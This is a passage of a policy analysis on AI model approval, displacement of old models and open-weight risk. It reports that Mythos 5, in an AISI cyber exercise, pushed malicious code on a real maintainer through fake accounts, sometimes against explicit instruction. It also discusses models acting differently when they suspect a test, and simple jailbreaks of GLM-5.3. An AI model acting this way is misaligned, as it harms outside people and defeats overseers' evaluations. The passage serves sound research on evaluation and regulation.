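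The reductions are relative, so if GPT-4o gave 40 undesired replies in 100 hard conversations about suicide, the October GPT-5 would have given about 19. OpenAI wrote the standard and chose the conversations, and pairs of clinicians agreed on a grade only 71 to 77 percent of the time. The automated scores suggest that the version of GPT-5 available when users demanded GPT-4o back was much worse than the October version. In August, OpenAI had claimed only that GPT-5 gave over 25 percent fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies.

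Even a modest improvement in safety matters at ChatGPT's scale. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning, which is about 1.2 million people a week out of roughly 800 million.

Demand, not regulation, kept GPT-4o available, so the case is not evidence that strict rules for new models keep old ones in use. It does show that people may keep using a riskier product when a safer one is on sale, as the committee expected hop and fruit growers to do with older fungicides. Someone who would have stayed with GPT-4o anyway is no worse off if a regulator refuses GPT-5, so the displacement formula does not count that person towards N, the amount of use the new product would have had. Some users may have preferred GPT-4o because it agreed with them. If so, the safety improvement itself slowed the switch to GPT-5.

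### Mythos 5 and the models before and after it

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced models can do. In July 2026, it asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network as a security exercise. AISI had left internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

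In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation for AISI. They started each run just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every one of 25 runs, although when asked separately it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. After the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs. Opus 4.8 also continued the attack in many runs, as did two Claude models newer than Mythos 5 (Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1). The newest Claude model in the study, Opus 5.5, never did.

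The researchers then built 100 other simulated exercises to find out how common the behaviour was. These started earlier, before the model had planned an attack. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Developer | Model, oldest first | Runs | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
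| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |

Newer models were not consistently safer. The rate for Claude models rose sharply with Mythos 5 and then fell almost to zero, while the rate for OpenAI's models rose with each release.

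The same policy could therefore have had opposite effects a few months apart. Suppose these rates measured all the risk from each model. Permanently refusing Mythos 5 in June would have left users with Opus 4.8, and the refusal would have raised risk only if:

s × 8 > 60

This requires s, the extra use of the old model for each use of the new one prevented, to be above 7.5. If users switch one for one, s is at most 1, so the refusal would have reduced risk. Refusing Mythos 5.1 in September would have left them with Mythos 5, and the condition becomes:

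s × 60 > 0.3

In the second case, refusing Mythos 5.1 raises risk if even one in 200 of its would-be users stays with Mythos 5. This closely resembles the case of fosetyl-Al.

The low rates for older models may partly reflect a lack of skill. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, their written reasoning mostly referred to practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. The reasoning of newer Claude models more often referred to the harm or the limits of the exercise. Opus 4.8 also ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs, so its rate might have been higher in longer tests. A less capable model is still safer while the obstacles remain, but its good record is weak evidence of how it would behave without them.

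### How test awareness weakens the comparison

During the exercises, Mythos 5 considered in only 2 percent of runs whether someone was testing its alignment, which AISI (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. Later Claude models considered the possibility of such a test much more often, and models that suspected one generally did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models were safer or only better at spotting tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

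A simple calculation shows how much awareness could hide. Assume that a model never attacks when it suspects a test, and that it suspects one in a share a of its runs. Then:

rate when unsuspecting = observed rate ÷ (1 − a)

Mythos 5.1 attempted an attack in one of 300 runs, or 0.33 percent. If it suspected a test in 90 percent of runs and held back in all of those, its rate in the rest was about 3 percent. For that rate to match Mythos 5's 60 percent, it would have had to suspect a test in more than 99 percent of runs.

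This seems to favour the view that Mythos 5.1 is safer, but that inference assumes that suspicion arises equally often in all the exercises. An exercise that offers a tempting chance to attack a stranger may also look more like a test. If a model became suspicious in exactly the 60 percent of runs where it would otherwise have attacked, its suspicion could hide every attack. Opus 5.5's record of no attacks has a similar weakness. If it suspected a test in 90 percent of its 300 runs, only 30 runs were informative, and no attacks in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10 percent.

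Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat everything as simulated. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the results it was receiving were fabricated. It may have attacked more readily because it expected no one to be hurt, so the 32 percent figure could overstate how readily it would attack in real use. But believing that a situation is simulated is a poor excuse, because a model can be wrong about this, as Mythos 5 was when it described real people as simulated during the July incident.

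Anthropic also measures test awareness in its own audits. It gives an investigator model tools to examine the tested model's internal activity, and a judge model scores whether awareness of a test influenced a substantive choice. The share of audit transcripts scoring above Anthropic's threshold was 32 percent for Opus 5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 43 percent for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company says little about how much better or worse that awareness made the models behave. Measuring this is possible in principle, since Anthropic had already audited a version of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, with its test awareness suppressed.

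A different simulation showed a much smaller improvement. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in Anthropic's assessment, severely harmful actions occurred in about 30 percent of Mythos 5.1's runs, down from roughly 80 percent for an earlier Mythos model. At those rates, refusing Mythos 5.1 would raise risk only if s was above 30 ÷ 80, or 0.375. Both tests suggest that Mythos 5.1 is safer than its predecessor, but they give very different thresholds for the share of users who would have to stay with the old model before a refusal raised risk.

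### What developers report about each new model

Developers usually publish a system card, a report on safety tests, when they release a major model. Anthropic's cards for 2026 show improvement on many measures, but with frequent exceptions. A card from June reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was better aligned than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures and much less sycophantic, so training seems able to reduce the kind of sycophancy found in GPT-4o. But the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published the same month, reports that the model's replies about suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects. Anthropic largely corrected this by changing the standing instructions the model receives on the company's website.

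The June card also rated Mythos 5's alignment as roughly equal to that of Opus 4.8. A regulator relying on this comparison would have expected little change in risk from replacing one with the other. AISI's exercises later found attack rates of 60 and 8 percent for the two models. The exercises test only one narrow kind of misbehaviour, with safeguards off, so the overall rating could still be right, but they show that an average across many tests can hide a large difference in one that matters.

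The later cards are equally mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes less misaligned behaviour than in Mythos 5 but slightly more than in Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit limits or falsely claim to have finished a task. It was also less honest under pressure, and it gave bad answers to simple harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, without the extra safeguards used in Anthropic's products, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. Opus 5.5 also had a perfect record in AISI's exercises, so the model least likely to attack strangers on its own initiative can also be the most likely to help a user do it.

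Behaviour varied, but capability rose steadily. Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall hacking ability of any model Anthropic had released, and three weeks later Opus 5.5 equalled or beat it on every cyber test in the card. Biology results followed a similar trend. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's findings from an exercise in which expert teams worked with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the results would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the exercise suggests that models are becoming more useful but does not show that Mythos 5.2 could help someone carry out a dangerous project.

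### How often a model misbehaves and how much harm it could do

A "safer" model can mean one that misbehaves in a smaller share of uses, or one that is limited to less severe harm at worst, whether it does the harm itself or helps someone else do it. A new model can be safer in the first sense and less safe in the second.

In April 2026, Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, as quoted in an online summary, *Section 4a*, called the model the best aligned the company had released by a significant margin, but also probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic explained that the model was much more capable than earlier ones, including at getting around restrictions, and that people were giving it more autonomy. Each failure could therefore do more damage, even though the model misbehaved less often.

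GPT-4o is close to the opposite case. It often gave bad replies to vulnerable people, which can do very serious harm to a person in crisis, but it had little ability to attack computer systems. The Decoder describes an AISI simulation of a 32-step cyberattack in which GPT-4o stalled early, while Mythos Preview completed every step in its best attempts.

A made-up example shows how either quantity can decide which model is more dangerous. Suppose people use a model for 10 million sensitive conversations a year. The old model causes one unit of harm per 1,000 conversations, and the new model causes one per 2,500. But the new model could also contribute to a disaster that does a million units of harm, which the old model is too weak to cause. The table compares two possible values for the annual chance of that disaster.

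| Expected harm per year | Old model | New model, 0.1% chance of disaster | New model, 1% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| From ordinary conversations | 10,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| From disasters | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 5,000 | 14,000 |

If the annual chance of disaster is 0.1 percent, the new model's better everyday behaviour makes it the safer choice. At 1 percent, the possible disaster outweighs that improvement. The two models are equally harmful at 0.6 percent. Clinicians can measure ordinary harm by grading a few thousand replies, but no existing test could reliably distinguish a 0.1 percent chance of disaster from a 1 percent chance. The comparison may therefore depend mostly on the chance of disaster, which is the hardest number to estimate.

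### Why the risk of disaster does not add up in the same way

The displacement formula assumes that risk rises in proportion to use. That is roughly true of bad replies to distressed users, since each conversation adds its own small chance of harm.

The chance of an AI-assisted disaster depends much less on total use than on whether a few determined attackers can get a capable enough model, or whether a few highly autonomous systems go wrong. A million extra people asking for recipes do not make an attack on a power grid more likely. Even among attackers, the risk may not be proportional to their number. If 20 attackers each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing the same disaster, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64 percent. Stopping half of them cuts it to 40 percent, a reduction of just over a third.

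The displacement formula therefore needs a separate term for disasters. Let r_old and r_new now include only ordinary harm per use, and let D be the harm from a disaster. Let q_new be the annual chance of a disaster if the regulator approves the new model, and q_old the chance if it refuses. The change in expected harm over a year is:

change caused by refusal = N × (s × r_old − r_new) − D × (q_new − q_old)

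In the example above, if every user switches to the old model, refusal adds 6,000 units of ordinary harm. It also removes 1,000 units of expected harm from disasters if the chance of disaster was 0.1 percent, or 10,000 if it was 1 percent, so it reduces total harm only in the second case. If only half of the users switch and the rest do without, refusal adds 1,000 units of ordinary harm, which a 0.1 percent chance of disaster is enough to cancel out.

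The amount of use now also affects the decision. In the original condition, N cancelled out, so if refusing a product was harmful for 100 acres, it was also harmful for 100,000. Here ordinary harm grows with N, but the chance of disaster may not. If people had only one million sensitive conversations a year, the new model would prevent 600 units of ordinary harm, less than the 1,000 it adds through a 0.1 percent chance of disaster. On these grounds, the case for approving a powerful model is therefore weaker if it would have few users than if it would replace GPT-4o for hundreds of millions of people.

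The extra term can also favour approval. If people can already get an equally capable model elsewhere, q_new and q_old are almost the same, and the original condition applies again. If the new model replaces one that is just as capable but behaves worse or has weaker safeguards, q_new may be lower than q_old. Mythos 5.1 may be an example, since it is at least as good at hacking as Mythos 5 and attacked outsiders less often in both sets of simulations. Approval could also lower q_new if defenders use the new model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

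### Could old models be the lesser danger?

The main reason to trust an old model is that its weakness limits the damage it can do, however badly it behaves. A model that stalls early in a simulated cyberattack cannot carry out the whole attack, whether or not it recognises that it is being tested. Its safety does not depend on a developer's claims about its character or on filters that someone may learn to evade. For a regulator worried mainly about disasters, keeping GPT-4o, despite its faults, could be better than approving a well-behaved model that can break into thousands of computers.

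Old AI models also have a longer record of use, which can reveal their faults, whereas nobody had properly studied the cancer risk of many old pesticides. By the time OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, hundreds of millions of people had used ChatGPT, and the model's tendency to flatter users was widely known. Cancer from a fungicide may take decades to appear and is almost impossible to trace to one product. Serious AI failures are often easier to see, though slower harms, such as emotional dependence, can also go unnoticed for a long time.

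But this argument is persuasive only if the old model is much weaker than the new one. Developers now release frontier models every few months, so refusing the newest one usually leaves its immediate predecessor in use, not a model from 2024. By September 2026, Mythos 5 was itself an old model. A regulator who refused Mythos 5.1 because of its hacking ability would have left vetted users with Mythos 5, which had nearly the same ability and behaved worse.

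Users can also extend an old model's limits by connecting it to better tools or giving it more time and autonomy, which may remove the practical obstacles that stopped Opus 4.8 in many of AISI's runs. A long record helps only if people have already used the model in the ways that matter. Mythos 5 had been out for several weeks before AISI found what it would do with internet access and no cyber safeguards. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", partly because of such incidents with models it had already released.

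The case for keeping the old model is therefore strongest when the new one is the first to reach a dangerous level of ability, and weakest when the new one is about as capable but better behaved. Regulators may find it easier to recognise a jump in ability before release than a change in behaviour. In June, Anthropic's tests showed that Mythos 5 was its most capable model at hacking, but they gave little warning of how much more often than Opus 4.8 it would attack outsiders.

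## Open-weight models that cannot be recalled

OpenAI ran GPT-4o on its own computers, so it could change the model's safeguards and eventually switch it off. It could not have done either to copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. If a government refused to approve a new closed model, whose parameters the developer keeps private, some users might turn to open-weight models that no regulator could later withdraw.

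### What a recall can still do

After a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), a government can still order websites to stop offering the file, cloud companies to stop running the model, and businesses not to use it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights that summer and decided against it.

None of these measures would affect private copies. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The larger one is about 61 gigabytes, small enough to store on an ordinary laptop, and it runs on a single high-end graphics processor. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that developers who release a model this way permanently lose the ability to monitor its use, improve its safeguards, control who has access or withdraw it. Anyone with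 a copy can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

The EPA had more control over pesticides than a government has over open-weight models, because farmers needed new supplies each season from a manufacturer the agency could find. A power plant stays in one place and eventually wears out, but private copies of a model do not wear out, and their owners can make them more capable with further training. The risk may therefore grow after the government has lost control of them. It may fall if people repair the software flaws the model can exploit, but the model's age alone does not reduce it.

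A recall would also mainly stop harmless uses, because law-abiding companies would obey it and criminals with private copies would not. A regulator that wrongly refuses a model can reverse its decision, as the US government did with Fable 5 after 19 days, but it cannot undo an open release. That is a good reason to be stricter with new open models than with new closed ones, and a rule that refused only closed models would do the opposite.

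### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368.

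The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it will keep growing by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. Earlier open models lagged by 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B), 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) and 95 days (Kimi K3) at release, with no clear trend. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

Open models seem to be further behind in cybersecurity. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models for the research group Epoch AI using an index of hacking ability. The best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That is between GPT-5.4, released in March, which scored 157, and GPT-5.5, released in April, which scored 162. GLM-5.3 was therefore about six or seven months behind when Epoch published the comparison in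 mid-October. Its lag at release was shorter, since it had already been out for about a month. Epoch warns that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

AISI tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, released in June. It did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier on short hacking tasks, and one released nearly seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. AISI had found that open models released between January and September 2025 trailed closed ones by six to ten months.

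| Estimate | Open model | Abilities compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | General | 177 days |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |

The three-month and six-to-seven-month figures do not conflict, because they measure different abilities and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after Epoch's comparison. The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. One possible reason is that developers can train for public tests, so the shorter estimates may understate the gap. The programmer Simon Willison reports that, on a different index from the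 one Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked ahead of every closed model except Claude Opus 5.5.

If these gaps persist, a government that refuses the strongest closed model withholds abilities that an open model may offer two to ten months later.

### Who would switch to an open model?

For most people who use chatbots at home, the easiest substitute is an older closed model in the app they already use. Some developers on OpenRouter probably switched to older Claude models during the June suspension of Fable 5, but there are no comparable figures for home users. Few home users could run a leading open model themselves. Mozilla reports that the best model that fits on a single graphics processor scores 23 points below the overall leader on a general index. Home users could use an open model through a website, but a government can order the website to remove the model.

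Companies are more likely to switch. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79 percent used open models and 71 percent closed ones. Half used both, so they could move work between them fairly easily. By August, eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter were open-weight.

Much of this use is driven by price rather than regulation. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), a software executive said that open models had spread because the leading closed ones were "too expensive", and Mozilla's technology chief said that cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Opus 5.5. A refusal does not drive a company to an open model if it would have chosen one anyway.

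Other companies have reasons to stay with closed models. Mozilla found that open models made it into finished products or services 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Developers most often blamed the cost of computing (27 percent) and concerns about security, privacy or compliance (26 percent). Only 17 percent said the models were not good enough. On a test of professional work, Fable 5 led the open model Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 63 percent of direct comparisons.

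Refusing new closed models would remove some of that advantage. Suppose the US government had refused every closed model released after Fable 5.1. By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been about as capable as the best closed models still on sale, by Raschka's measure, and more companies would have chosen a model based on price. The longer refusals continue, the more users are likely to switch to open models.

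Malicious users already have good reasons to prefer open models, because nobody can monitor a private copy or ban its owner. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks SaferAI, a safety non-profit, gave it in offensive hacking and in biology with both beneficial and harmful uses. Anthropic then tested the model's successor. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its result is consistent with SaferAI's and with AISI's test of GLM-5.2, in which refusals rarely got in the way.

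How much a refusal reduces malicious use therefore depends on the closed model's safeguards. If they work, most attackers could not have misused the new model anyway, and refusing it changes little. If attackers can get past them, the refusal denies them a model several months ahead of the best open one. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Tom Uren (2026) argued prematurely in June that open models had already made it pointless to restrict Anthropic's Mythos models. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. His argument was stronger by September, when GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview.

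There is still little evidence of how much harm open models have done. In early autumn, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that not much had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. After a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but admitted he was nervous about it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on a web browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that had not yet reached users. Lambert replied that a criminal would also have to lure victims to a malicious website. That is true, but it is a modest obstacle, and a month or two is too short to show that the model is safe.

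### Measuring what a new model adds

Assessing marginal risk, the risk a new model adds, is especially important for open-weight models because the developer cannot recall them after release. OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss is a well-documented example.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company first confirmed that the unmodified gpt-oss-120b was below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability. OpenAI then asked whether attackers could train the model to reach that level in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether releasing it would significantly increase what open models could do in biology. In biology, a model reaches the threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

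Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI tried to estimate the harm an attacker could do with an open-weight model. They assumed the attacker had expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They then trained one version to do as well as possible on biology tasks with a web browser, and another on hacking exercises. They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model below the High threshold, and with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking).

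The version of gpt-oss trained for biology scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and below it on the others. It generally beat the open models, though often by little. On four outside tests, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. On a test of diagnosing failed laboratory procedures, even the ordinary version of gpt-oss beat all three open models by a statistically significant margin. On most of the other tests, at least one open model already did about as well as the ordinary version. OpenAI concluded that the marginal risk was minimal and released the model.

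This was a more serious test than checking whether the released version refused dangerous questions, since attackers can remove the refusals. It probably exaggerated the marginal risk in one respect, because the researchers trained gpt-oss to be more dangerous but didn't do the same to the other open models. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, and it could test only the training methods of 2025, while people will still have copies of the model when better methods exist.

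OpenAI also tested whether gpt-oss crossed a fixed threshold. A model that could help a novice make a weapon might add little risk if a similar model was already available, but that would be a weak reason to release it.

### When a rival has released something similar

Company safety policies measure added risk from different starting points. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so an equally dangerous model from another company could count in favour of release. OpenAI compared the help a model gives novices in biology with the help available from 2021 tools. Google DeepMind's threshold for biological and similar weapons used a world without generative AI as its baseline. A rival's new model does not change either OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's baseline.

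Some policies also let a company relax its safeguards after a rival's release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed this if another developer released a system with similarly dangerous abilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI had to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause, on the reasoning that the company's own addition to the risk would then be small. Anthropic promised that if it used the clause, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Companies revise these policies often, so later versions may differ. GLM-5.3 is the kind of release these clauses were meant to cover, because it combined strong hacking ability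 with weak safeguards.

The reasoning resembles the National Research Council committee's case for approving weakly oncogenic pesticides that would displace stronger ones, because both judge a new product against what people would otherwise use. A new fungicide reduces risk only by replacing another one on the same crop. A new open model can similarly reduce everyday harm, such as bad advice, by replacing a worse model for ordinary users. But attackers can keep both models and use whichever suits them, so for deliberate misuse the new model may give them more options but cannot remove any, although it may also help defenders. The committee also wanted a fixed risk limit of about one in a million, however dangerous the existing products were, while the clauses on rivals' releases have no such limit.

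An obvious objection to marginal-risk assessment is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose a regulator allows any model that adds no more than 5 percent to the existing risk. Ten successive models could each pass, and the total would rise by:

1.05¹⁰ − 1 = 0.63, or 63 percent

Companies could also justify their releases by pointing to one another. If company A weakens its safeguards because of company B's model, B can then cite A's model to weaken its own. OpenAI's promise to remain stricter than its rival would slow this process, but OpenAI could still weaken its safeguards as the rival weakens its own.

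Defenders of marginal-risk assessment can reply that refusing the next model does not remove the earlier ones. If open models have already raised the risk, a regulator has to start from today's level of risk, and comparing a new model with the 2021 level may block a release that would change almost nothing. This argument is good for a single release but weaker as a general rule, because the regulator's decisions today determine next year's baseline.

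A regulator could instead compare each model with what is available now and also limit the total increase in risk since a fixed date. With a limit of 20 percent, only three of the ten models in the example could pass, since a fourth would bring the increase to about 22 percent. The committee similarly advised the EPA to consider all the oncogenic pesticides on a crop together. Such a limit would be difficult to apply to AI, because nobody can measure the risk of catastrophe this precisely. It would also work only if it covered every important developer, including those abroad.

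### Would refusing closed models slow down open ones?

Refusing a closed AI model might affect the open models that come after it, whereas refusing fosetyl-Al did not make the older fungicides better or worse. Open developers can train their models on a closed model's answers, which is called distillation. They can also learn which approaches work by seeing what a closed model can do. If they depend heavily on closed models in these ways, refusing new ones would delay dangerous open models, which would be an important benefit of refusal.

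Some evidence suggests that closed models help open ones. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with techniques similar to those it had used for o3. In the misuse tests, Wallace and colleagues used o3 to write some of the practice material for their biology training, which shows that a closed model can help make an open one more dangerous. *Kimi K3*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes DeepSeek as extremely quick to turn to reasoning models. It attributes the Kimi K3 model to a Chinese company improving its data, algorithms and other known ingredients, with far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI. Following a proven approach seems to be much cheaper than discovering one, but the article's account also suggests that much of the progress came from the open developers' own engineering.

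The gap between closed and open models has also been fairly stable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average general lag of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. This is consistent with open developers following closed ones, but it could also happen if both groups benefited from the same published research and better chips.

Mythos Preview offers a rough test of whether withholding a closed model holds back open ones, because Anthropic never released it to the public. In April 2026 the company gave it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. By September, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had similar hacking abilities, although Z.ai presumably had no access to Mythos Preview. Keeping that model private therefore did not stop an open developer from nearly catching up within about five months. But GPT-5.5 had been publicly available since April and scored slightly higher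 than GLM-5.3 on Epoch's hacking index, so Z.ai could have learned from it or from other public models. The case therefore does not show what would happen if a government refused to approve any of them.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Let L be the time an open model would normally take to catch up with a new closed one, and f the fraction by which refusing the closed model slows open developers. The time to reach the same ability becomes:

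L ÷ (1 − f)

If L is 6.5 months, roughly Epoch's figure for hacking, and f is 0.2, an open model arrives after about 8.1 months, around seven weeks later than it otherwise would. If f is 0.5, it arrives after 13 months. If open developers can only copy, f is 1 and they never get beyond the last closed model the government approved. No study has measured f. It would probably be small after one refusal, because open developers could still learn from other closed models, and larger if several governments refused every new model for years.

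Refusals could also speed up open development by sending customers and investment to open developers, as the suspension of Fable 5 may have done for Z.ai. These developers would have fewer closed models to learn from, but if the extra money lets them buy more computing power, it could offset some of that loss.

Even if f is fairly large, the delay helps only if people use it to prepare. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If a regulator had refused the model to everyone, defenders would have lost that head start, and GLM-5.3 might still have arrived within the year. A regulator could keep most of the head start by refusing a public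 release but letting vetted defenders use the model, though a strict zero-tolerance rule would not permit this exception.
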